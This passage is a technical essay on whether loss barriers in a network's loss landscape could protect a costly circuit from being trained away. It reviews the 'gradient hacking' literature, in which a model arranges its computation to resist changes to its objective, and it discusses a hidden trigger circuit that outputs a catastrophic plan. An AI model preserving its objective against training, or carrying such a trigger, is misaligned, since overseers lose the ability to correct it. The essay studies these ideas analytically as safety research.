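# Can loss barriers protect a costly circuit from being trained away?

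## Circuits, training loss and the origin of the question

A loss barrier is a region of higher error between one setting of a neural network's weights and a better one. Training lowers the error in small steps, so a barrier could in principle stop it from reaching the better setting. AI safety researchers came to ask whether a mechanism that makes the network worse at its training task could persist because every way of removing it would first increase the error.

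### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. A classroom example may have two of them, a large language model has billions. Training requires a score for how badly the network does with its current weights, and this score is the loss. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review of the field, write it in the standard form

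$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the network's weights, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is its output on training example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference between them. The loss is the average penalty over the $n$ examples. For a language model, $x_i$ is a stretch of text, $y_i$ is the word that comes next, and the penalty is large when the model gives that word a low probability.

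Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out, for each weight $\theta_j$, how steeply the loss would change if that weight alone moved a little, and then moving the weight a short way downhill:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. With a large dataset, the full average takes too much computation to find at every step, so practitioners estimate the slope from a small random batch. This is stochastic gradient descent, and *Deep learning, stochastic gradient descent and diffusion maps* (2022) describes it as the same procedure with a noisy slope.

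### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of weights or units in a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They then traced the complete circuit a model uses to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 connections. Early in the network, one channel responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier text to the current position, finds the opening mark and copies its type forward.

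Ablation means switching a circuit off, with everything else unchanged, to see how the loss changes. Gao and colleagues ablated nodes by freezing them at their average activity. Performance on a task collapsed when they froze the few nodes in its circuit, but not when they froze all the other nodes instead.

Circuits are much less cleanly separated in ordinary networks, where nearly every weight is nonzero. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. At the level of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, ablating a task's own circuit hurt that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but varied a great deal between examples of it. Ablation can also mislead, because setting a component's output to zero may push the network far outside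 its normal operation and cause effects unrelated to what the component does (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). A harmful circuit with clear boundaries is therefore an idealisation that makes the argument easier to state but is hard to identify in a real model.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the original matrices. The method favours pieces of which only a few matter on any one input, so removing any combination of the others has little effect on the output. A circuit in this sense is a portion of the weights, so its presence or absence corresponds to a position in the space of weight settings that training moves through.

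Ablating the circuit is then a single long jump in that space, whereas gradient descent takes only short steps. The loss may be higher after the jump because other parts of the network had come to rely on the circuit, even if a quite different setting of all the weights would reach a lower loss without it. An ablation cannot rule out such a setting, and it does not measure the loss at the points in between.

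### Why a harmful part should vanish, and where the doubt comes in

The case for expecting training to remove a harmful part is short. If the step is small, the update rule above changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2$$

No term in this sum can raise the loss. Every weight that affects the loss moves in the direction that reduces it, including the weights in a harmful circuit.

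*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes what happens to a subnetwork H that feeds bad signals to another part X. In a single step, gradient descent degrades H's internal workings, scrambles its inputs, weakens its connections to X, makes X less sensitive to H and reduces X's own effect on the output. H cannot protect any part of itself that has a differentiable path to the loss. This view is based partly on the post author's long, unsuccessful attempt to build such a subnetwork by hand.

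But the formula describes one small step from one point. If all the slopes at that point are zero, it predicts no change to any weight, harmful or useful.

Whether this can happen away from the best setting depends on the shape of the loss. People usually picture the loss as a landscape, with each weight setting a place on the map and the loss its height. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) speaks of valleys where higher ground surrounds a low region. If the landscape were convex, a single bowl, there would be nothing to discuss, because in a bowl every point that no small change improves is already as low as any other. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and two weights are enough to see why. Take a network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and whose task is to return the input unchanged. On an input of 1 its squared error is

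$$L(a,b)=(ab-1)^2$$

The loss is zero at $a=b=1$ and at $a=b=-1$, but it is 1 halfway between them, at $a=b=0$. The halfway point is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in at least one direction. Here, the loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. A spurious local minimum is worse for training because no small change lowers the loss, even though a better setting exists elsewhere. The two-weight network has a saddle point but no spurious minimum, so training can stall but has no bad minimum to settle in.

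Early theoretical work compared networks to spin glasses, a type of disordered magnet, and concluded that in high dimensions saddle points dominate and poor local minima are exponentially rare. A crude version of the argument assumes that the loss at a flat point is equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others. A minimum must curve up in every direction, which has probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ if there are a million directions. In a real network the curvatures are not independent, and Huang and Deng caution that the assumptions behind the full spin-glass results remain unverified for practical architectures. They also describe proofs that deep linear networks, which chain multiplications together as in the example above, have no suboptimal local minima. Those proofs cover squared error and do not extend to cross-entropy, the penalty used in training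 language models.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on the spin-glass picture is that a near-optimal loss doesn't rule out a harmful circuit. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* concludes from the picture that a local minimum, if training does find one, probably has a loss close to the best possible. But a harmful circuit may well raise the loss only slightly, so a network at such a minimum could still contain one.

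Saddle points can also delay training without trapping it. With three weights in the chain, the loss becomes $(abc-1)^2$, which is much flatter around zero. If all the weights are 0.01, the downhill slope as they increase together is about 0.04 for the chain of two and about 0.0006 for the chain of three. Huang and Deng note that sufficiently deep linear networks contain degenerate saddles of this general type, which are harder for gradient descent to escape. A circuit found near one might look permanent on a short training run, even though a path of decreasing loss would still lead away from it.

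Early experiments hinted that both kinds of obstacle matter less than one might fear. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) reported that stochastic gradient descent sometimes ran into features, such as a ravine, that shaped its path, but found no evidence that local minima or saddle points slowed it. However, these experiments tracked the total loss, and a run can proceed smoothly yet still leave the network with a mechanism that slightly raises the loss.

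### From gradient hacking to a question about geometry

The idea that part of a network might resist its own training goes back to a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper examines the possibility that a trained network is itself an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one it was trained on. The footnote suggested that such a network might make itself brittle, so that any change to its objective would damage performance and gradient descent would leave the objective unchanged. Later that year Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, named the idea in a post, *Gradient hacking* (2019). He argued that because gradient descent is a local procedure, a network would not need to move the minima, only to create a ridge in the loss landscape that turns the slope in the desired direction.

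A few months later, John Wentworth (johnswentworth 2020) told a similar story in *Demons in Imperfect Search*, but his did not begin with a scheming network. A ball rolls down a hillside with a steep drop just to one side, behind a small bump. Random jostling would eventually carry the ball over the bump, but the bump grows taller as the ball rolls, until the ball can no longer reach the drop. Wentworth claimed that imperfect search can favour whatever structures happen to exploit its imperfections, and he included genes among his examples.

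In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) describe the t-haplotype, a stretch of mouse chromosome that kills or sterilises animals with two copies. It persists because males with one copy pass it to 90 to 100% of their offspring instead of the usual half. A circuit in a network trained by gradient descent has no offspring among which to compete, so the comparison shows that a selection process can retain a harmful part, but not that a loss barrier would.

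Attempts to make gradient hacking concrete went slowly. In *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021), Leo Gao summarised a long discussion among members of the open research group EleutherAI. They had tried to build an example by hand, but neither found a good one nor proved that none exists. Richard Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022) made the central condition explicit: the model has knowledge about possible courses of training, for instance about distant features of the loss landscape, that the training algorithm does not use. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) extends the debate to reinforcement learning, where a model's own outputs help determine what it trains on next.

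All of that concerns a network that has information about its training and acts on it. A circuit could also persist without any planning, because training is stuck in a valley of the loss landscape where the circuit remains. If no such valleys exist, a network couldn't deliberately use one to preserve itself either.

### Gao's two minima

In a second post, *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021), Gao turned from intentions to geometry. He pointed out that when the training data are fixed, the loss landscape of the whole network is the same function at every training step. Changing the weights moves the network to a different point on the landscape but does not change the landscape's shape. We can treat some weights as fixed and say that they shape the landscape for the rest, but gradient descent updates all of them. Any ridge is therefore already part of the landscape rather than something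 the network creates, and the remaining question is where training comes to rest.

His example, which he calls contrived, has two local minima. At one, the model's output is always optimal and the loss is 0.0. At the other, the output is optimal 99% of the time and extremely dangerous the remaining 1%, and the loss is 0.1. If training settles in the second minimum, the dangerous behaviour stays.

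If the dangerous outputs occur on 1% of the training examples and the rest incur no penalty, each bad example must carry a penalty of 10 for the average to be 0.1. With cross-entropy loss, a penalty of 10 means the model gives the right answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The dangerous behaviour therefore incurs a high loss wherever it occurs, and a minimum with lower loss exists. If training still doesn't remove the behaviour, the reason must be the shape of the loss landscape between the two minima.

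Gao gives no formula, but a single weight $w$ can reproduce his two values:

$$L(w)=1.5w^4-3.2w^3+1.8w^2$$

This curve has a minimum of 0.0 at $w=0$, another of 0.1 at $w=1$, and a hump of about 0.151 at $w=0.6$. Gradient descent with small steps ends at $w=0$ if it starts a little to the left of the hump and at $w=1$ if it starts a little to the right. Moving from the worse minimum to the better one would raise the loss by about 0.05 before lowering it.

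With only one weight, training can't go around a hump in the loss. With two weights, the hump becomes a ridge, which blocks training only if it has no gap. Each further weight adds a direction in which there might be a gap, and real networks have billions of weights. Gao suspected that "nothing too crazy happens in practice", largely because local minima become rarer in higher dimensions, but he admitted that he had no rigorous argument.

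An unwanted circuit can also survive training without a barrier around it. In another of Gao's examples, a classifier of handwritten digits works perfectly and uses its spare weights to check whether the input encodes the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. If it does, the classifier outputs a plan for catastrophe. No training image triggers the check, so the loss is the same with or without the circuit and creates no pressure to remove it. In other cases, removing the circuit may lower the loss, but so gradually that training ends first. According to Conjecture's post, a harmful subnetwork could survive an entire training run in a very flat region. Finding the circuit in the finished network would therefore not be enough to show whether it survived because of a barrier, a completely flat loss or a very gentle slope.

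To show that a loss barrier explains a costly circuit's survival, one has to establish three things. First, the kinds of networks people train must have spurious minima that contain such a circuit. Second, training must reach one of these minima and be unable to leave it, despite noisy gradients and finite step sizes. Third, where a real circuit has persisted, the barrier must be the reason.

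## What makes a circuit costly and what counts as a barrier

Whether a barrier can explain a circuit's survival depends on how the loss changes when the circuit weakens slightly, and on how low the loss can go in a network of the same architecture without the circuit.

### Slope and gap

Suppose a trained network with weights $\theta_c$ contains the circuit. To weaken the circuit, multiply the weights that carry its output by a factor $s$ a little below 1 and leave everything else alone. At $s=0$ this is an ablation. For a small reduction $\delta$, say 0.01, the slope is

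$$m=\frac{L(s=1-\delta)-L(s=1)}{\delta}$$

A negative $m$ means that the loss falls as the circuit weakens. The weakening has to be finite, because the derivative is zero for every circuit at a minimum of the loss.

The gap compares the network with the best one that lacks the circuit:

$$G=L(\theta_c)-\min_{\theta\in N}L(\theta)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all weight settings without the circuit, and the circuit is globally costly if $G$ is positive. Nobody can compute the minimum loss over $N$ for a large network, but finding one network of the same architecture with a lower loss and no such circuit is enough to show that $G$ is positive. Failing to find one doesn't show that $G$ isn't positive. Even if $G$ is positive, the circuit isn't the cause of the higher loss if the network could reach the same low loss while keeping it.

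The two measurements separate four cases.

| Circuit | Loss as the circuit weakens | Best network without it | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful at the margin | falls clearly | better | removes it |
| Invisible to the training loss | stays the same | no better | leaves it alone |
| On a shallow slope | falls very slightly | better | removes it slowly |
| Locally useful but globally costly | rises | better | may keep it |

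Gradient descent immediately starts to weaken a circuit that is harmful at the margin, but it removes the circuit completely only if the loss keeps falling all the way to $s=0$. A circuit that is merely too strong shrinks to a useful strength and stays there, and it then belongs in the bottom row.

The digit classifier with a hidden check for the factors of RSA-2048 is an invisible circuit, since no training image sets it off. Such a circuit may still fade, because many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step regardless of the data. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, a weight that receives no gradient keeps a fraction $1-\eta\lambda$ of its size per step. At $\eta=0.0001$ and $\lambda=0.1$, it halves in about 69,000 steps. Weight decay therefore makes an invisible circuit behave much like one on a shallow slope.

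Gradient descent moves slowly down a shallow slope. If the loss changes at a constant rate $g$ along some weight, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ needs $d/(\eta g)$ steps to move that weight a distance $d$. With a learning rate of 0.001, a slope of one in a million and a distance of 1, that is a billion steps. Slow change of this general kind occurs in practice. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) describes small networks that fit all their training data early and then drift for thousands of passes through it, apparently under weight decay, before they do well on new examples.

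A barrier can protect a circuit only if the circuit is locally useful but globally costly. In the other three cases, weakening the circuit lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, so training can remove the circuit without crossing a barrier. But a circuit isn't necessarily protected just because weakening it raises the loss, since weakening is only one direction in weight space and the loss may fall in another.

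In *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Gao argued that a self-preserving part of a network needs one of three things: a local minimum that happens to favour it, a defect in the optimiser that keeps the network away from minima, or a training loss that changes over time. A barrier belongs to the first case, and a shallow slope is closer to the second. If the loss changes, for example because the training data changes, a barrier may disappear, so any measured barrier applies only to the loss it was measured on.

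### The straight-line barrier

The simplest way to look for a barrier is to mix the weights of two networks in varying proportions. If $\theta_g$ is a better network without the circuit, the mixtures are

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_c+t\,\theta_g,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Researchers plot the loss along this line and report how far it rises. They disagree about what to measure the rise from. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtract the mean of the two endpoint values:

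$$B_{\text{mean}}=\max_t L(\theta(t))-\tfrac12\big[L(\theta_c)+L(\theta_g)\big]$$

They applied this formula to error rates at 30 evenly spaced mixtures and treated a rise of less than 2% as no barrier. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *BUMP* but state it only for networks with roughly equal losses.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, instead draw a line between the two endpoint losses and take the greatest height above it:

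$$B_{\text{line}}=\max_t\Big\{L(\theta(t))-\big[(1-t)L(\theta_c)+tL(\theta_g)\big]\Big\}$$

They reason that a loss which changes at a steady rate from one network to the other should count as having no barrier. Lin and Wang follow this convention. The two formulas agree when the endpoint losses are equal, so the choice hardly matters when comparing two equally good networks. They also agree at the midpoint, $t=\tfrac12$. Entezari and colleagues used only the midpoint in their experiments, having found that this changed their results by less than 0.0001.

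With a costly circuit the endpoint losses differ by definition, and neither formula gives quite the right quantity. What matters for escape is the climb from where training now stands:

$$C=\max_t L(\theta(t))-L(\theta_c)$$

A line of algebra gives

$$B_{\text{mean}}=C+\tfrac12\big[L(\theta_c)-L(\theta_g)\big]$$

The mean convention counts half the loss gap between the two networks as part of the barrier, so a more costly circuit appears better protected. The other convention, which measures from the line between the endpoint losses, never falls below $C$ either, because that line never rises above $L(\theta_c)$. For example, if the loss along the path is $1-t^2$, it falls from 1 to 0 without ever rising, but $B_{\text{mean}}$ is 0.5 and $B_{\text{line}}$ is 0.25.

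The choice of loss in the formula also matters, because gradient descent follows the training loss, while many published barriers use test data. In one of Lin and Wang's experiments, the test-loss barrier stayed close to zero for most of the period they scanned, but the training-loss barrier didn't collapse until late in that period. A test-loss barrier near zero therefore doesn't rule out a barrier in the training loss.

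Calibration also complicates what counts as a barrier. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the weights of independently trained wide networks and got networks that were about as accurate as the originals but had higher test loss. The loss barrier nearly vanished once they multiplied the networks' raw outputs by a suitable constant, which changes how confident the predictions are but not which answer ranks first. The original barrier may not be the relevant one, even though gradient descent works on the uncorrected loss. In a network with an ordinary linear last layer, multiplying the outputs by a constant is the same as multiplying that layer's weights and biases by it, so the correction moves the averaged network off the straight line between the originals in weight space. If the correction also worked on the training loss, it would trace a bent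 path around the barrier.

### The best-path barrier

Gradient descent has no reason to keep to a straight line. The best-path barrier allows any continuous path $\gamma$ from the current network to a suitable target and asks for the one whose highest point is lowest:

$$B^*=\min_{\substack{\gamma(0)=\theta_c\\ \gamma(1)\in T}}\ \max_t L(\gamma(t))\;-\;L(\theta_c)$$

The target $T$ is the set of all networks that lack the circuit and have a lower loss than $\theta_c$. If $B^*$ is positive, the loss rises at some point along every path from $\theta_c$ to $T$.

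The formula can be pictured as water rising over the loss landscape. At a low water level, the costly network lies in a pool of its own. As the water rises, pools merge, and at some level the network's pool first joins one with a deeper floor. Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues (2019), in *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology*, proved that this level is the lowest maximum loss that any path from the network to a deeper minimum can have. This is because an underwater path to a deeper minimum first exists when the pools merge.

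The shape of the loss near a minimum doesn't determine the height of this pass. *Loss Barcode* (Barannikov, Voronkova and colleagues, 2020) points out that two minima with identical surroundings can require very different climbs. Finding the nearest ridge isn't enough either, because the minimum on the other side may have a higher loss than the one the network is leaving. The paper calls the necessary climb the "minimum obligatory penalty" for reaching a lower loss.

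Their target differs slightly from $T$ because it is any point with a lower loss, including one that still contains the circuit, so their penalty is at most $B^*$. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) fixes the ends of the path at two particular trained networks. If one is the costly network and the other belongs to $T$, the climb defined in that paper is at least $B^*$.

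A barrier's height cannot be calculated exactly for a network with millions of weights. Draxler and colleagues start from a straight line and bend it toward lower loss, but the highest point on the resulting path gives only an upper bound. Finding one low path therefore rules out a high barrier, while a failed search could mean either that the barrier is real or that the search was poor.

Upper bounds can be combined. If the loss never exceeds 0.3 on a path from network A to network B, and never exceeds 0.5 on a path from B to C, then it never exceeds 0.5 on the joined path from A to C. A researcher who finds a high-loss direct path between two networks can sometimes find a lower-loss path through a third.

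### Why the target includes relabelled copies

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, moves a network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes. A layer of 10 hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the total for a network is the product of the counts for its hidden layers.

A network with two units is enough to show how badly a fixed target can mislead. Let

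$$f(x)=\max(0,u_1x)+\max(0,u_2x)$$

and let the task be to return the size of $x$ without its sign, with $x=1$ and $x=-1$ as the training examples. The weights $(u_1,u_2)=(1,-1)$ solve it, with one unit handling positive inputs and the other negative ones. The weights $(-1,1)$ swap the two jobs and solve it equally well. Halfway between them both weights are zero, the network returns 0 for everything, and the mean squared error is 1. By either convention, then, there is a straight-line barrier of 1 between two copies of the same network.

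Curved paths help only partly here. Both weights must change sign to get from one copy to the other. When the first of them reaches zero, the network outputs 0 on one of the two examples, so the loss is at least 0.5. If training starts at $(0.9,-0.9)$, where the loss is 0.01, the loss can fall steadily on the way to the copy at $(1,-1)$, but it must rise by about 0.49 on the way to the copy at $(-1,1)$. Anyone who chose the second copy as the target would therefore report a barrier that training doesn't need to cross.

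*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a cleaner version for linear networks with invertible weight matrices. If the product of two layers must equal an invertible matrix, the determinant of each layer's matrix is never zero along a zero-loss path. The determinant therefore can't change sign, and the zero-loss solutions fall into separate pieces. Swapping two hidden units flips the sign, so when there are at least two, relabelling them connects solutions that no zero-loss path would otherwise join.

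For straight lines, researchers search for the ordering of hidden units that gives the lowest barrier. In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), two networks count as linearly connected if some reordering of the second one's hidden units keeps the loss low along the straight path between them. The definition of $T$ does the same for curved paths, because $T$ includes every copy of every better network.

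The network with the costly circuit also has relabelled copies, in which different weights carry out the same computation. A network therefore counts as "without the circuit" only if the computation is gone from the whole network. If it were enough for the computation to be gone from particular weights, swapping some units would count as removing the circuit, even though the network would behave exactly as before.

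### One weight: a real barrier

A function of one weight shows how the different measures relate. It is a simple curve and not the loss of any actual network:

$$L(a)=(a^2-1)^2+0.2(a+1)+0.0024$$

A positive $a$ means that the costly circuit is present with strength $a$. The squared term has equally deep minima at $1$ and $-1$, and the term $0.2(a+1)$ tilts the curve so that the positive side is worse. The constant at the end makes the lowest value zero.

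Setting the derivative to zero gives $a^3-a+0.05=0$, which has three solutions. The costly minimum is at $a\approx0.974$, with a loss of 0.40, and the better minimum is at $a\approx-1.024$, with a loss of 0. Between them, the loss peaks at 1.21 at $a\approx0.05$.

Both measurements put the circuit in the bottom row of the table. The loss rises if $a$ falls slightly below 0.974, and ablating the circuit by setting $a=0$ triples the loss to 1.20. The gap in loss between the trained setting and the best setting without the circuit is 0.40.

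To escape, training would have to climb from a loss of 0.40 to 1.21, a rise of 0.81. With one weight, the straight line is the only route, so the best-path barrier is also 0.81. The mean convention subtracts the mean of the endpoint losses, 0.20, from the peak and gives a barrier of 1.01. The other convention subtracts the line between the endpoints, which removes almost exactly the tilt and leaves the hump of the squared term, giving a barrier of 1.00.

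### Two weights: the same line without the barrier

Now give the function a second weight $b$ that can do the same work as $a$ in the squared term:

$$L(a,b)=(a^2+b^2-1)^2+0.2(a+1)+0.0024$$

At $b=0$ this is the old curve, with the same three points and the same losses. What has changed is the direction at right angles to it. The curvature along $b$ at any point on the old curve is

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial b^2}\bigg|_{b=0}=4(a^2-1)$$

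At $a\approx0.974$ this is about $-0.21$. The loss falls as $b$ moves away from zero in either direction, so the costly minimum has become a saddle point.

There is a simple path from there to the better minimum. Keep $a^2+b^2$ constant and go round in a half circle of radius 0.974. After a turn through the angle $\varphi$, the loss is approximately

$$0.40-0.195\,(1-\cos\varphi)$$

which falls all the way. At a quarter turn the circuit's strength $a$ has reached zero, $b$ has taken over its work, and the loss is 0.205. At a half turn $b$ is back at zero, $a$ is $-0.974$ and the loss is 0.01. A short slide along the axis to $a\approx-1.024$ removes the rest.

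| Measure | One weight | Two weights |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, highest loss minus mean of endpoints | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Straight line, greatest excess over the line joining endpoints | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Straight line, climb from the costly point | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best-path barrier | 0.81 | 0 |

The straight-line figures are unchanged because the line is the same. The peak is still there, but with two weights a path can go around it. A straight-line barrier, however high, therefore doesn't prove that anything protects the circuit. Setting $a$ to zero still triples the loss, because $b$ hasn't been adjusted to compensate.

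In practice, nobody knows a path like the half circle in advance. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, search for low paths by adding sine waves to a straight line and adjusting their sizes, then record the highest loss among 50 points on the resulting path. In the two-weight example, a single sine arch of height 1.1 in the $b$ direction lowers the highest loss from 1.21 to 0.44. The remaining climb of 0.04 is a good upper bound on the barrier, but it would be wrong to call it a barrier because the true value is zero.

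Real networks nest inside larger ones in much the same way. Adding a hidden unit with all its weights at zero leaves the output unchanged. In *Loss Barcode*, Barannikov and colleagues prove that this kind of enlargement lowers the pass out of a minimum. They argue that old minima generally become saddle points in the larger space, and that from each of them a descent leads to a new, lower minimum. Joining these descents to the old path gives a route between the new minima that goes no higher than before. But the theorem concerns only the height of the pass. The starting minimum drops too, so the climb from the minimum to the pass need not shrink, and the theorem doesn't show that the climb is zero in every large network.

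### An open path that training does not take

Even in the two-weight example, gradient descent can fail to leave. The slope along $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=4b\,(a^2+b^2-1)$$

which is zero whenever $b=0$. If training starts with $b$ exactly zero and $a$ anywhere from just above the peak to about 1, no step ever changes $b$. The network settles at the costly point and stays there with a downhill path on either side.

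Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, analyse a similar two-variable function with a saddle between two minima. Gradient descent reaches the saddle only from starting points on one axis, and a random start has zero probability of lying exactly on that axis. Any other start either diverges or reaches a minimum. They also prove that, for any smooth loss and a small enough constant step, gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a particular saddle point if the loss curves downwards there in some direction. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddle points that form continuous families. Neither paper covers saddle points with no curvature, such as the one at zero in the chain of three weights.

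Under these theorems, gradient descent can still stay near the costly point for a very long time, though not forever. Near that point, each step multiplies $b$ by about $1+0.205\,\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.01, $b$ takes about 5,600 steps to grow from one millionth to 0.1. The growth is slower when the circuit is less costly, because the downward curvature in this example is almost equal to the size of the tilt. If the tilt is 0.002 instead of 0.2, the gap between the two settings shrinks from 0.40 to 0.004, and the same growth takes about 575,000 steps. A slightly costly circuit could therefore outlast a training run with no barrier around it.

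The network counterpart of $b=0$ is the extra hidden unit with all its weights at zero. Its outgoing weights receive no gradient because the unit outputs nothing, and its incoming weights receive none because nothing downstream uses the output. This is true for every training example, so the randomness of small batches doesn't move the weights. Older proofs of escape relied on noise, but Lee and colleagues note that batch noise often doesn't vary enough in every direction for those proofs to apply. Practitioners normally start from random nonzero weights, which makes an exact trap unlikely, but the weights could still be close to one.

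A low path can also be hard to follow because of its shape. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) traces low paths between local minima and a global minimum of a small network. The loss is flat and slightly bumpy for most of the way, then drops steeply close to the global minimum. Along the flat stretch, the weights change but the network's output barely does, so the slope gives almost no indication of where the drop is. Barannikov and colleagues similarly note in *Loss Barcode* that even where a low path must exist in principle in a very large network, finding it may take an arbitrarily large amount of computation.

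## The argument that a barrier could protect a circuit

Four premises together would show that a loss barrier can keep a globally costly circuit in a network.

1. Existence: the training loss has local minima at which the network contains the circuit, although the same architecture can reach a lower loss without it.
2. Adaptation: the rest of the network has adjusted to the circuit, so every route to a better network without it first raises the loss.
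3. No climbing: training does not cross a rise of that size.
4. Arrival: ordinary training, from ordinary starting weights, ends up at such a minimum.

The existence premise is about a particular architecture and dataset. A proof that every local minimum is also a global one would refute it for that case, as the proofs for deep linear networks do. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) comes close to such a proof for the models it analyses, showing that every local minimum that is also a minimum-norm point (roughly, one that computes its function with the smallest possible weights) has zero loss. But mathematicians have proved that some small nonlinear networks have spurious minima (local minima that are not global).

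Training may still be slow to remove a costly circuit even if a theorem rules out bad minima. In the same paper, the best way down from a bad saddle point may lower the loss only in proportion to $t^N$, where $t$ is the distance moved and $N$ grows with how much the model has to learn in one step. At $t=0.1$ and $N=6$, $t^N$ is one millionth. A circuit could therefore persist near such a point without a barrier, because training is slow there.

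The adaptation premise is easy to mistake for something weaker. Suppose a harmful unit adds $h=3$ to an output that should be zero, and another unit has learned to add $c=-3$. Let the loss be

$$L(h,c)=(h+c)^2+0.001\,h^2$$

where the small second term is the harm the unit does even when the other one compensates for it. Ablating the harmful unit raises the loss from 0.009 to 9, a thousandfold. But if both units shrink together, the loss falls all the way to zero. The network has adapted to the harmful unit and there is still no barrier. To satisfy the premise, every coordinated change has to fail as well, so a single low path refutes it. A network can even sit at a local minimum and fail this test: if the floor of its basin is flat, the weights can move sideways at constant loss until they reach a place where the loss falls.

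The no-climbing premise holds for gradient descent with small enough steps, but noisy gradients or large steps could break it. A bad minimum supports the arrival premise only if some ordinary training runs reach it. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) show that local minima do attract training in a family of two-layer networks, but that extra units make the global minima easier to reach. The existence and arrival premises can therefore both hold in a small network, while bad minima are less of a concern in a larger one.

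### Gao's three cases

In *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Gao describes three types of self-preserving part in a network. A convergent one relies on a favourable local minimum, and a nonconvergent one exploits a defect in the optimiser. A nonstationary one influences the loss itself, as a model can in reinforcement learning, where its behaviour affects its later training data. If the loss is fixed, only the first two types are possible, and only the convergent type involves loss barriers.

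Gao arrived at this classification after failing to design by hand a group of weights that would stay stable while shaping the loss for all the others. Gradient descent changed the designed weights too, and he expected them to drift in whatever direction made the goal they enforced easier to satisfy.

He doubts that the convergent case is common because local minima are rare in high dimensions, because stochastic gradient descent in theory doesn't get stuck at saddle points, and because in practice it seems biased towards solutions that do well on new data. He admits that the theory rests on many simplifying assumptions. One convergence proof he cites requires a slope that changes smoothly, which excludes networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output zero for negative inputs. Another covers ReLU networks and shows that they reach a global minimum, but only if they are massively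 overparameterised and the data meet certain separation conditions.

A bias towards solutions that generalise is weak evidence that a network has no slightly costly circuit, since a network can do well on new data and still contain one. Convergence to a global minimum would be much stronger evidence, because a network at a global minimum can't contain a globally costly circuit. Gao still wouldn't call that network safe, because it might contain circuits that don't affect the training loss.

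He also points out that developers often stop training very large models before they converge, because this makes better use of computing power. Such a model may not be at a minimum, and training could still have been removing a costly circuit when it stopped.

### A ridge beside the model

In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger suggests that a model might arrange its computation so that any change to its objective would sharply raise the loss, and gradient descent would then not change the objective. Richard Ngo examines this idea in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*. He imagines that gradient descent is increasing some trait of a model because the trait improves the model's score, and that the model is set up to fail if the trait grows too much.

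If the failure begins at a sharp threshold, the slope just before it still pushes the trait upward. Gradient descent moves in discrete steps, so it eventually crosses the threshold, the model fails, and the next update pushes the trait back. This repeats until something else changes. If the failure instead grows gradually, the trait settles where the penalty for failing balances the benefit of having more of the trait. In both cases the model does incur the penalty, so gradient descent also acts on whatever produces that penalty.

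A sketch with two weights shows what happens next in the gradual case. Let the loss fall steadily as the trait $x$ grows, and let $k$ set the strength of a penalty that begins at $x=0$:

$$L(x,k)=-x+\frac{k}{2}x^2,\qquad x\ge 0$$

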